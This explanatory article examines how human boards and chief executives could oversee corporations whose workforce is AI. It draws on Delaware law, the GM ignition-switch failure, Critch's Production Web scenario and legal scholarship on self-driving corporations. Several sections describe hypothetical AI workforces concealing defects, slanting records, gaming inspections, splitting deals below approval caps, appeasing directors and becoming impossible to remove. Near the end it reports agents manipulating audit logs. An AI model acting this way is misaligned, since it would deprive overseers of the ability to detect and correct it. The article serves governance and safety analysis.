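# Human boards and chief executives in corporations run by AI

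## Who controls a corporation and what an AI workforce changes

A corporation is a company that the law treats as a person separate from its owners. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court, but humans have to act on its behalf, and corporate law divides that work among shareholders, directors and officers. An AI-run corporation would keep all three. Below them, AI systems would do the work that employees and managers do today, including running operations, drafting strategy and writing reports. Apart from some small trials, nobody has run a business this way. The worry is that the AI workforce might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its owners or directors do not intend, and that the people with the legal power to stop it would not find out, or would be unable to do much about it if they did.

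### The legal organs

Delaware law is the usual reference point for American companies. Most Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, according to Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide for practising lawyers. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors either manages the company or directs the people who do, and each director must be a natural person. An AI system therefore cannot be a director of a Delaware company, however much of the company's work it does.

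Shareholders elect the directors. Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove directors without cause, although they usually need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Shareholders can also sell their shares, but they do not run the business and cannot dismiss the chief executive. As Practical Law reports, a Delaware court held in 2015 that shareholders could not even amend the bylaws to let themselves remove and appoint officers, because this is a business decision for the board. The board appoints and supervises the officers and makes the largest decisions itself, such as selling the company. The officers, led by the chief executive, run the firm day to day and propose its strategy.

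Directors owe the company and its shareholders two basic duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves fully and to act as an ordinarily careful and prudent person would in similar circumstances. A director can breach it by failing to act when a careful person would have, though judges avoid imposing liability for decisions that look wrong only in hindsight. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in the corporation's best interest, not their own. If a board abdicates its powers, a court can treat that as evidence that it breached the duty of loyalty.

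A board can delegate powers to officers without abdicating, as long as it can still review what they do. Delaware courts look at why the board delegated, what task it handed over and whether the directors kept the ability to discuss or approve the result. A board that gave its operations to AI systems and kept a right of review would probably argue that it had only delegated, but it is less clear whether the board could use that right in practice.

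### How a defect reaches the board, or fails to

Directors can consider only the information that reaches them. General Motors fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that could cut the engine while the car was moving, and took 11 years to act on the problem. GM commissioned an inquiry from Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, whose team held more than 350 interviews and went through more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. The inquiry produced an unusually full record of how information can fail to reach the top of a company.

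Valukas told the Senate Commerce Committee that Ray DeGiorgio, a GM engineer, approved an ignition switch that fell far below the company's own specification. The switch went into production in 2002. Fortune (2014) reported that DeGiorgio told nobody and that investigators could find nobody else who knew. In 2004 some GM engineers found that a light touch on the key could stall a moving Cobalt. One engineer forwarded the complaint to DeGiorgio and asked whether the switch met its specification for torque, the force needed to turn it, but DeGiorgio never replied.

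Others saw the stalling without knowing its cause. In November 2004 engineers took possible solutions to two committees, but no fix resulted, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Staff hesitated to report problems to their superiors or write down safety concerns. They used the term "GM nod" for the habit of agreeing to a plan in a meeting and then doing nothing. The engineers who later investigated never compared the old and new versions of the switch. An outside expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer did, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*.

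GM engineers identified the switch defect in 2005, but the recall did not come until February 2014, by which time the defect had killed at least 13 people. Valukas concluded that company lawyers failed to heed warnings about punitive damages and that senior officials, including the chief executive, Mary Barra, knew few details of the defect, according to a summary in Insurance Journal (2014). *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle* (Huddleston, 2014) relays a claim from an anonymous Wall Street Journal source that the directors never received the internal reports on the switch.

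The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed that top management was unaware of the problem. It wrote to Valukas that he had left out material showing that the highest levels of management regarded stalling as a safety defect. If so, senior managers at least had a standard for recognising the danger, and ignorance explains less of the delay.

The table below shows how information generally travels from the first test to a vote. The middle column shows who can drop or reword it in a company run by humans. The right-hand column replaces the employees and middle managers with AI. That column is inference, because nobody has observed a large company working this way. The "board pack" is the set of papers that management sends directors before a meeting.

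| Step | Who can drop or reword it today | With an AI workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Test result or complaint | The engineer who sees it first | An AI system logs and reads it; perhaps no human ever does |
| Investigation | Engineers and safety staff, who decide what to compare | AI systems, possibly copies of one model, make that choice |
| Committee or department | Managers, who weigh the repair against its cost | AI systems weigh it against the targets they work to |
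| Summary for the chief executive | Senior managers and lawyers | The chief executive reads an AI draft |
| Board pack | The chief executive and staff | The chief executive approves papers that AI systems wrote |
| Vote | Directors, by not asking | No change |

Some of these changes would help. GM's people worked in "silos" and did not share what they knew, whereas an AI system with access to every complaint, test and lawsuit could have connected the stalls with the airbag failures very early. But the information would pass through fewer separate minds. Valukas told the senators that his team had tested each employee's account against the documents and other witnesses. If copies of one model run the tests, keep the files and answer the investigator's questions, those sources are no longer independent checks on one another. Customers, regulators and plaintiffs' experts would still be outside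 the company, and a board might come to depend on them more than it does now.

### Formal and real authority

Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, gave the classic account of the gap between legal power and actual control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). In a large company, many shareholders each hold a small fraction of the stock. None has much reason to study the business or much hope of organising the rest, so managers control property they do not own. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership and control. In an AI-run corporation, the human managers could also lose control, to systems with better information about the business than they have.

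Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out how this can happen without anyone breaking a rule. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever holds the information. In their model a principal (a board, say) has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent (management) looks into them and recommends one. The board learns what the projects are worth with probability E, which it can raise by putting in more effort, and the agent learns with probability e. The board's favourite project would earn it B. The agent's favourite would earn the board only αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the interests of the two agree. The board can then expect

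u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of its effort. The first term covers the cases in which the board knows enough to choose for itself. In the second the board knows nothing, the agent does, and the board approves what the agent recommends. That is the sensible course, because some of the projects are bad enough to make a blind choice worse.

In an invented example, a board informs itself on one issue in ten and its managers on nine in ten. The managers' choice then goes through 81 per cent of the time, although the board could overrule them every time. If the board's preferred choice is worth 100 to it (B) and the managers' choice is worth 90 per cent of that on average (α = 0.9), the board can expect about 83, before subtracting the effort of informing itself. If α is 0.5, it can expect about 51. Overload and urgency make the board even less likely to be informed (a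 lower E). Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it.

The model fits an AI workforce rather well, partly because the agent in its basic version does not respond to pay. AI systems would probably raise e. They could also lower E by increasing the number and speed of decisions, unless directors use AI tools of their own to keep up. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on α, which the model treats as known and greater than zero. The model therefore does not cover a subordinate whose favoured plan would on average harm the principal. With a workforce like that, approving papers unread is no longer the safer course for a board, but the board will keep doing it as long as it believes α is high.

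### Boards were passive before AI

Human-run companies have the same weakness. Myles Mace, a professor at Harvard Business School, interviewed more than 100 chief executives and board members for *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971), according to the encyclopedia article *Myles Mace*. Mace found that directors gave advice when the chief executive asked for it, provided limited discipline, and replaced the chief executive in a crisis, according to *The Revolution in Corporate Governance, The Monitoring Board* (Dent, 1981). They did not set strategy or ask significant questions.

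Dent attributes this more to the structure of the job than to negligence. Most outside directors had full-time posts in other industries. They met for a few hours once a month or less, and the chief executive controlled the papers they read, which usually came too late to digest. In one survey he cites, the median director spent a little over 70 hours a year on the job, including preparation. An 1874 inquiry into the Pennsylvania Railroad had already described outside directors as ciphers.

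Mace's interviews are more than fifty years old and depend on what people chose to tell him. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses better evidence, a year of complete minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Boards saw more than one option on only about 1 per cent of issues, and they voted wholly or partly against the chief executive in 2.5 per cent of cases. But they asked for further information on 8 per cent of issues and took some initiative of their own on about as many. In 63 per cent of meetings, the board did at least one thing besides agree. In at least two cases, a board forced out a chief executive in a way that no public record would have revealed.

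These companies were unusual because the state owned nine of the eleven outright and ministers appointed the directors. The boards may also have had more influence than the low rate of disagreement suggests, since a chief executive who knows the board will refuse a proposal may not make it. The minutes do not record what people said to each other outside the meetings, so they cannot show whether this happened.

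Plenty of companies get by with boards that approve nearly everything, partly because people further down can check the chief executive. A finance director may refuse to sign, an engineer may call a regulator, and a deputy who wants the chief executive's job may keep a list of the chief executive's mistakes. An AI workforce would leave fewer of these people, or none. In *The Board as Bee*, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg asks how directors can know when to replace a chief executive who is also their main source of information about the organisation. In an AI-run corporation, the chief executive would depend in a similar way on the AI workforce for information about its own work. Replacing the chief executive, the remedy that Mace's directors kept for a crisis, would also be much less effective, because the new one would inherit the same AI workforce and read its briefings.

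### Three kinds of departure and a three-part test

A board pack that doesn't mention a faulty switch looks the same to directors whatever the reason for the omission. With an AI workforce, there are three reasons to consider, each calling for different checks.

The AI workforce may have made an honest error by misreading the torque data and reporting the part as sound. Anyone who repeats the test without using the same model will find the mistake.

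An AI workforce may faithfully pursue a badly chosen target. Suppose the board asks for lower warranty costs, and the AI systems begin to record engine stalls under a category that does not trigger a repair. Costs fall as the board wished, and every figure in the report is accurate. More testing will not help much, because somebody has to ask what the target left out, and the directors who approved it may be slow to do so.

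The system may instead have pursued goals of its own, and left the switch out because a recall would interfere with them. The underlying records and the answers to directors' follow-up questions could then be slanted in the same way as the pack. An inspection that would catch an error might miss this, because a system that recognises an inspection can prepare for it.

Humans depart from their instructions in comparable ways. GM was under heavy pressure to cut costs. Its investigators missed the link to the airbags, its committees let the proposed fixes lapse, and one engineer, whatever his reasons, told no one about the shortfall.

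A board that wants to correct such a departure has to notice it, understand what has gone wrong and how much it matters, and then change what the company does. Each kind of evidence about AI-run corporations, from court cases to simulations, should be tested against these three tasks of detection, judgement and correction. Success at one task is little evidence of success at the others. If the internal reports never reached GM's directors, the directors failed at detection, and a better flow of information might have saved lives. More information would have made little difference to the committees of 2004, which already had the problem and some possible solutions in front of them.

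Correction also depends on how the AI workforce has departed from what the board wants. The workforce itself can repair an error or rewrite a bad target once the board orders it to. But if the workforce has goals of its own, the board has to restrict or replace the systems that would normally carry out its orders.

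## Scenarios in which boards approve what they cannot check

Much of the worry about boards and AI workforces comes from scenarios, which are invented accounts of how the future could unfold. A scenario can show the steps by which directors who keep all their powers could end up approving things they cannot check. It does not show how likely this is, and each added step is another way the account could be wrong.

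### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a future in which many AI systems and institutions act and none is in charge. Critch calls it the "Production Web" and gives several versions of it.

In the first version, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and technology companies build it into competing "management assistants". The assistants analyze a company's cash flows, workflows and communications, and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and settle some disputes. It spreads through nearly every industry, replacing managers at various levels and sometimes the chief executive. Companies that keep humans in charge of most decisions fall behind.

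The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, and they begin to trade with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until the group needs no input from other companies. One member develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

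Outside checks weaken as this happens. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks run by humans are too slow, and audits reveal little without the old paper trail. Customers enjoy plentiful cheap goods, which makes it hard for anyone to prove harm in court.

The directors are still in office, but even the "concerned and overwhelmed Board members" cannot tell "whether these companies are serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too many people depend on them for anyone to shut them down. Resources that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, gradually run out.

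Critch does not describe a board meeting or say what papers the directors receive, whether they hire an outside expert, or whether any of them tries to switch the software off. The directors are concerned, so they have detected something, but they fail to judge it, and by the time the answer is clear it is too late to correct the problem.

In another version the banks automate too, and regulators respond by demanding regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. Some countries require less reporting, attract the companies and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance, so the reporting requirement fails even if every report is honest.

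A faster version replaces companies with decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that make deals and hold money on their own behalf. Some of them run anonymous news sites, which publish true information chosen to make human companies more willing to do business. Within 150 days they have arrangements with almost every major company. A board at one of these companies could verify every article it read and still be influenced by the sites' choice of what to publish.

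Critch varies the details of his scenario to show that the outcome does not depend on them. He describes companies' competition to produce as a "robust agent-agnostic process", which means it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who is in front. If Critch is right about companies, a single board that insists on checking its AI systems protects only its own company and may lose business to a less careful rival.

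*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Critch and David Krueger, contains an earlier version of the idea. In that version, autonomous corporations outcompete and replace all human institutions, and people lose their influence because the corporations no longer need to trade with them. The Production Web adds human directors who stay in their jobs, which makes it more useful for thinking about boards.

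### Christiano's question and Critch's answer

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, challenged the story in the post's comments. He could not see why shareholders would do so badly if the AI systems were aligned with them. He argued that an aligned company could automate everything, trade as fast as its rivals and still pass the proceeds to its owners. He also asked why its automated chief executive would not "sit down with the board to discuss the situation openly" if the wider economy was heading for disaster.

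Critch answered that the board would already have given up its meetings with the automated chief executive. In his account, the directors and the chief executive at first hold regular "alignment check-ins", at which the directors correct its course. The board then decides that the check-ins are slowing the company down and tells the chief executive to act without them more and more often. If the chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". Each board wishes that boards at other companies would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle.

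He compares this kind of failure to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, even though both would be better off if neither did. The invented figures below show what a company earns in each case.

| | Rival keeps check-ins | Rival drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps check-ins | 3 | 1 |
| Company drops check-ins | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns one more by dropping its check-ins. Both companies therefore drop them and earn 2 each, though they would earn 3 each if both kept them. But if unreviewed decisions cost a company 2 on average, through bad contracts or lawsuits, the bottom row falls to 2 and 0, and keeping the check-ins becomes the better choice in both columns. Critch's mechanism therefore works only if the harm from unreviewed decisions falls mostly on other people or arrives late, and in the Production Web it does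 both.

Christiano did not accept that the automated chief executive in this account was aligned at all. He considered it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its directors happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He noted that 0.9999, unlike 1, becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times.

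If each unreviewed decision preserved 99.99 per cent of what the directors intended, and the losses compounded, about 37 per cent would remain after 10,000 decisions. The weak point is the assumption that losses compound, because an AI system that was trying to serve the board, which is roughly what Christiano means by an aligned system, would go back and repair earlier mistakes.

They also disagreed about the cost of staying in control, which Christiano thought was tiny. He estimated that if everyone else reinvested 99 per cent of their income and he reinvested 95 per cent, his share of the economy would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If growth is simply proportional to reinvestment, the fall is nearer a third.) Critch replied that small advantages add up, and that the easiest way to keep one's influence is often to copy or invest in the faster competitor.

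Reinvestment is an imperfect guide to what a company loses by waiting for a board meeting, because a delay can lose a whole contract. Suppose two companies start at the same size and one grows by 20 per cent a year. If check-ins reduce the other's growth to 19 per cent, after ten years it will be 92 per cent of its rival's size. If they reduce it to 10 per cent, it will be 42 per cent of its rival's size. Boards could probably tolerate the smaller loss for a long time. Neither man offered evidence about which case is closer to the truth, and the answer surely differs between a securities trader and a cement maker.

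Christiano's argument about silence is stronger than Critch's. A board can waive routine meetings and still tell its chief executive to stop and call the directors before doing anything hard to reverse. An aligned system would follow that instruction. Critch's story could happen only if the board waived this instruction too, or if the system failed to recognize when it should call.

But the directors in Critch's scenario have already heard a warning and overruled it. A fuller explanation would help them detect and judge the problem, but they still could not correct it if that required many companies to act together. Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives would not arrange that joint action themselves. Christiano agreed with Critch that an aligned system would not automatically succeed at bargaining, but he doubted that the subject needed much special research.

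### Speed and concealment

Two different dangers run through this exchange, and a board would need different defences against them.

An AI workforce may follow its instructions and answer every question truthfully, but act so quickly that the answers come too late. For example, the directors might learn in March that the company signed 4,000 supply contracts in February, and that cancelling them would stop production. Ordinary controls can work in this case. The board can cap the value of deals made without approval, require a delay before irreversible steps, and have people examine a sample of decisions. These controls slow the company down, so competition discourages them, but a board that accepts the slower pace gets real information.

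If the AI workforce conceals what it is doing, the same controls may falsely reassure the board. The systems could split a large deal into pieces below the cap, or describe an irreversible step as routine. With more frequent check-ins, directors would just hear more accounts prepared by the systems, so they would need evidence that the workforce did not produce.

Critch's phrase "merely appeasing" fits both cases. In the comments he described a chief executive that obeys an order to go faster, but in the story the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" shaped by early business success. Christiano took that as a plain statement that the firms were misaligned, and Critch said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned".

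Directors' lack of time might also lead a system to conceal things from them, even if nobody instructs it to. If developers train the system to keep directors satisfied, a reassuring summary can earn the same approval from busy directors as a good decision. The fewer decisions the directors examine, the less the training can distinguish between the two.

### Pressure on leaders and owners

Ajeya Cotra's *What we're doing here* (2023) describes similar pressure without the factories and robots. It considers a possible future, which she calls the "obsolescence regime", in which AI makes all the most important decisions. Leaders who will not defer to AI lose to those who will, so a human chief executive may keep the title only by following its advice. Directors face the same pressure, since a board that overrules good advice will answer to shareholders for the results.

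*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, adds a reason why the process would be hard to reverse. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, a company needs still more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove the systems from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse, so on this account AI systems gain control without seizing it. The paper compares this dependence to a country's reliance on its power grid, which it could shut off only by doing itself immense harm.

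*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies the argument to whole societies. It predicts that firms with strict human oversight will fall behind, partly because AI will work too fast for people to supervise. The economy could then gradually stop serving human interests, even while each AI system pursued the local goal it was given. Auditors who checked any one system against its instructions might find nothing wrong.

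The paper also considers people whose only remaining economic role is to own capital. They would still hold shares and elect directors, so the legal structure of the corporation would survive, but it is uncertain how much that would be worth. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), whose earlier work the paper discusses, raise the possibility that AI competition could leave humans too weak to preserve their property rights. MacInnes and colleagues (2024) argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". They were writing about states, which can tax, legislate and go to war, so their claim applies only partly to companies. A company usually operates under a government that can change the rules for all its competitors at once.

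Owners may also fail to notice because the company is doing well by the measure they watch. A commenter on Critch's post objected to equating share value with value to shareholders. A pension saver who owns part of a chemical company also drinks the water downstream. If the board asks only for a higher share price, an obedient AI workforce can deliver that and leave the saver worse off. But this doesn't fully answer Christiano's puzzle, which was about owners who stop receiving any benefit. Those owners would notice missing dividends long before they understood the AI systems.

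### Would copied managers be easier to direct?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, is much more hopeful about how such a company would work internally. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai relies on filtered reports and cannot follow 200,000 employees. Copies of the AI version could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything the copies saw. Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for the mega-Sundar.

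Patel claims that such a firm would have no employees pursuing aims other than the company's profit. It would also have none of the silos that divided General Motors. If a board could reliably instruct the central system, it would probably find this company easier to steer than any large company today.

In a footnote to that claim, Patel makes an exception for the relationship between shareholders and the AI systems that manage the company. Their conflict of interest gets worse, Patel writes, because the systems "suddenly know everything" while shareholders still know "roughly nothing". If the managers in the earlier example of Aghion and Tirole's model were informed on every issue, they would get their way 90 per cent of the time instead of 81.

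Patel's essay therefore supports the view that copying makes a firm easier for an AI chief executive to direct. A human board gains much less from it. Copying would also spread a mistaken or hostile goal to every department. Patel expects the copies to communicate partly through internal numerical representations instead of words, so directors would have no minutes of those exchanges to read.

Patel expects the market to discipline such firms in a broad sense, since profits and losses come from outside and a company cannot simply plan them. That would expose an AI workforce that was wasting money, but it would do little about the Production Web, whose companies are extremely productive. Patel gives his picture only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right.

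### Governments and the power to recover

Carl Shulman, another researcher commenting on Critch's post, argued that governments would step in. The leading powers regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, officials would hear about the danger in time, and only a few governments would have to agree. Shulman thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its own user would remove most of the risk, but he accepted that competition was the main reason anyone would give a poorly aligned system enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

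Critch was less confident that governments would cooperate. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would keep reducing their control over their technology until humanity died out. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns rivalry between cultures. It doesn't measure how likely boards are to lose control of their companies, which could happen many times without threatening anyone's survival.

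Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the steps that such stories treat as one. They argue that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may hand consequential decisions to AI and still keep effective decision rights, replacements for the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment requires that people first lose meaningful influence and then lose every realistic way of regaining it. Each step needs its own evidence, and the paper gives no probability for the whole sequence.

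The paper describes the relation between AI and its overseers as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that matters, and C_control for the combined ability of people and institutions to understand, monitor and stop them. Nobody has a common unit for the two, so the equation is a way of organising questions. It does help with a weakness in the competitive scenarios, which tend to treat any growth in the gap as a loss of control. A growing gap can be safe if the controls began with a wide margin, and a constant gap can already be dangerous.

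For a company, that margin includes things the scenarios leave out, such as a second supplier, staff who can run the plant by hand, or enough cash to survive a month's shutdown. A company with these could recover from a bad year even if its board had dropped its weekly check-ins. Competition may reduce them too, since spare capacity costs money and a rival without it can charge less.

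## The self-driving corporation in legal scholarship

The fullest legal account of companies run by AI, Armour and Eidenmüller's *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), is also based on competition. The two Oxford law professors predicted that once algorithms managed better than people, businesses would have to do without human decision-makers to keep up. They concluded that corporate law would then serve less to protect shareholders from managers and more to protect everyone else from the company.

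### From assistant to director

Armour and Eidenmüller start from the standard view that corporate law exists largely to limit the costs of separating ownership from control. On this view, harm to outsiders is a matter for other laws, which apply to everyone.

Companies first use AI as an assistant. A company that automates decisions needs fewer employees, and an automated process carries out its instructions as given, so self-interest among lower-level employees does the company less harm. But someone has to choose the data, test the models and set their goals, work that Armour and Eidenmüller call "data governance". Mistakes in it can affect the whole company, so the board has more to oversee. As of 2013, only 3 per cent of American public company boards had a technology committee.

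Even how a firm scores a model matters. Suppose a firm uses one to screen 1,000 complaints, 20 of which describe a dangerous fault. If the model flags ten and all ten are genuine, its precision is perfect because it raised no false alarms. But its recall is only 50 per cent, and the other ten dangerous faults never reach a human. A busy manager may well prefer that model because it raises no false alarms. Armour and Eidenmüller also warn of "dashboard myopia", in which a company watches its share price and turnover because they are easy to measure, and neglects ethics and long-term risks.

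AI then takes over small companies inside a larger group, which "Self-Driving Corporations?" calls "self-driving subsidiaries". A system does not have to match humans at everything to run a company that does one thing, such as holding a bundle of loans or operating a single driverless taxi. The parent company gets cheaper management. It also limits its losses, because someone hit by the taxi can normally claim only against the subsidiary that owns it.

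In the last step, algorithms replace the directors of independent companies, where the law allows it. Human managers have their own interests, whereas algorithms, according to Armour and Eidenmüller, pursue the goals they are set "precisely and thoroughly", so choosing the goal becomes the main problem. German law requires a company's management board to act in the company's best interests, which leaves room for judgement. For an algorithm, someone would have to specify how much the share price counts, over what period, and what to do when goals conflict. Armour and Eidenmüller ask whether anyone would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear power plant mainly for a short-term rise in its share price.

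A well-chosen goal would not prevent every accident. "Self-Driving Corporations?" uses the term "algorithmic failure" for an unlawful act by an algorithm that causes physical or financial harm. Fear of personal liability discourages human managers from taking some of the risks that lead to such harm, and a company without human managers loses that check.

### Who pays for algorithmic failure

Armour and Eidenmüller lean towards strict liability, under which the company pays for the damage whether or not anyone was careless. The company chooses the algorithm and profits from it, and can usually prevent a failure more cheaply than the software's supplier. But strict liability does little if the company has no money.

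Suppose a subsidiary owns one taxi worth $50,000 and nothing else. Each year, its software has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs $5 million. The expected harm is $5,000 a year, but the parent can lose only the taxi, so its expected loss is $50. A safety device that costs $1,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent an average of $2,500 of harm a year but save the parent only $25, so a parent that cares only about money will not buy it.

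Their preferred remedy is compulsory insurance, with proof of cover required for registration. If the insurer set the premium at the expected loss, the device would cut it from $5,000 to $2,500 and pay for itself. This works only if the insurer can tell that the device makes the taxi safer.

They also consider making shareholders pay in proportion to their holdings. After the taxi accident, a shareholder with 1 per cent of the shares would owe $49,500. This would give owners a strong reason to care about safety, but it would also discourage investment, and owners could hide behind chains of foreign companies. Armour and Eidenmüller reject a very high minimum capital requirement because it would keep new firms out and because losses may have used up the capital by the time victims need it.

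They would also require founders to declare at the start that the controlling algorithm's goals fall within a permitted range. The authorities would wind up any company whose algorithm's goals moved outside that range. The declaration is of little use unless somebody can verify the goals.

Armour and Eidenmüller doubted that countries would adopt such rules together. They expected governments to attract AI investment with lax laws, at least at first, and thought it naive to rely on voluntary cooperation. Some countries apply the law of the place where a company's managers work, but a self-driving corporation could put its management wherever registration was easiest.

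### Delaware tries a self-driving subsidiary

Delaware now has a draft law for something close to the self-driving subsidiary. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026) would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, in a 30-month trial. An AI agent would manage each AIC, and a single owner, either a person or a Delaware company, would supply the capital. An AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking.

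The owner would not normally be liable for the AIC's debts if it kept the AIC adequately capitalised. The owner would lose that protection if it used the AIC for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking, or let the AIC do business that the owner should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Courts would presume that the agent knew every fact it held or could derive, and that it intended the foreseeable results of its acts. A victim could then sue the AIC without having to find a human who had that knowledge or intent.

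Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal identity makes an AI agent's conduct traceable and gives claimants a definite party to recover damages from. Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes law into AI systems, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes law professor David Hoffman, who called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about companies outsourcing their liability.

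Delaware's motives fit the prediction about competing jurisdictions fairly well. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary, incorporation brings in about a third of the state's revenue, Texas and Nevada have been luring companies away, and the Secretary of State has cited the money AICs could raise. The draft still requires an owner to top up the capital when it runs low, and applicants must swear that they can shut the agent down. Its protection relies mainly on capital, the tool that Armour and Eidenmüller trusted least, and Fasken reports that critics are asking whether it should also require insurance. Legislators are due to take up the bill in January 2027.

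### The natural-person rule

Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, which excludes companies as well as AI systems. This rule would not affect an AIC, because an AIC would have no board. Möslein's 2018 chapter *Robots in the Boardroom* compares the rule across countries. California and Germany also require human directors, and Britain requires at least one. Liechtenstein lets legal entities sit on boards, so an AI system might become a director there if someone could first give it the legal form of a company.

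Even Delaware's rule may have a gap, because a company's charter can change who holds the board's management powers and, on one reading that Armour and Eidenmüller mention, can dispense with the board entirely. They argue that once companies could run themselves, the rule's main purpose would be to put humans in charge of oversight. The rule doesn't require those humans to understand what they oversee. But directors also have a duty to supervise whatever they delegate, and Möslein thinks this would require a basic grasp of how their AI systems work, though not of every line of code.

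Most of the AI "directors" in the news have not been full directors. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said that it had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board. Vital helped the firm approve two investments, but it was never legally a director. The other members treated it as an observer, and someone at the firm admitted that it was not yet really AI. In 2024 IHC, an Abu Dhabi holding company, gave a system called Aiden Insight an observer's seat without a vote. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in 2025 that its system, SKAI, would be a voting member of its board. The announcement alone does not establish that SKAI's vote would count in law, and the human members could outvote it in any case.

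Zhaoyi Li's article *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) proposes that the law let AI systems serve as independent directors, always in a minority, after training on past board decisions. She hopes they would be less self-interested than human directors and more reliably independent of management. Legislatures would have to drop the rule that directors must be natural persons, guarantee a number of seats for humans, set terms and voting rights for the AI directors, and let shareholders sue them. Heminway reviews the article in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026).

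Li anticipates many of the objections, including biased training data, reasoning that nobody can follow, and human colleagues who give the AI director's view too much weight. Heminway, who advises boards and sits on some, is not persuaded to suggest an AI director. But she points out that directors already use public AI tools not built for boardrooms, and asks how different that is from what Li proposes.

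In a company with an AI workforce, an AI director could at least read everything in the board pack and much of the material behind it. The director's independence would depend on who built it. If it ran on the same model as the workforce, it might repeat the workforce's mistakes and share any goals of its own that the workforce had.

### Do algorithms do as they are told?

Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche criticize the optimism about machines in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2019). The fallacy is to compare a real arrangement with an ideal one, in this case fallible human directors with flawless technology. Somebody has to choose and set up the technology, and that person has interests too. Armour and Eidenmüller accept part of this. They cite the paper when discussing the choices humans make in setting up automated systems, and they note that managers might misuse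 AI to entrench themselves.

The legal writers worried less about the machine itself than about the people behind it. Möslein thought that an AI director was unlikely to breach its duty of loyalty, because it would have no personal interests to serve. Armour and Eidenmüller considered even this imprecise, because they thought an algorithm acts in neither good nor bad faith and simply optimises its goal. Möslein also expected that experts could predict an AI director's compliance through a "straightforward analysis" of its code, so the law could rely more on inspecting algorithms in advance and less on judging directors afterwards. He recognised that shareholders, boards and courts lacked the skill to inspect the algorithms, and that state inspection could threaten the freedom to run a business.

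Changes in the technology have since undermined this confidence. Armour and Eidenmüller reported that about 95 per cent of machine-learning applications learned from examples that humans had labelled, and they expected this method to dominate for the foreseeable future. They thought AI would do little to help directly with most strategic questions, because each is rare and specific to one firm. Language models now learn mostly from unlabelled text and can draft a paper on almost any strategic question, though the advice may be poor. Their behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can determine a model's goals by reading its code.

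A board also cannot assume that automated decisions follow instructions. Fasken refers to recent security incidents in which AI agents ignored instructions, manipulated records and audit logs, and coordinated through a shared message board. Armour and Eidenmüller did warn that AI progress was unpredictable and that things could look different within a few years, which is why they wrote early.

### A human board above an AI workforce

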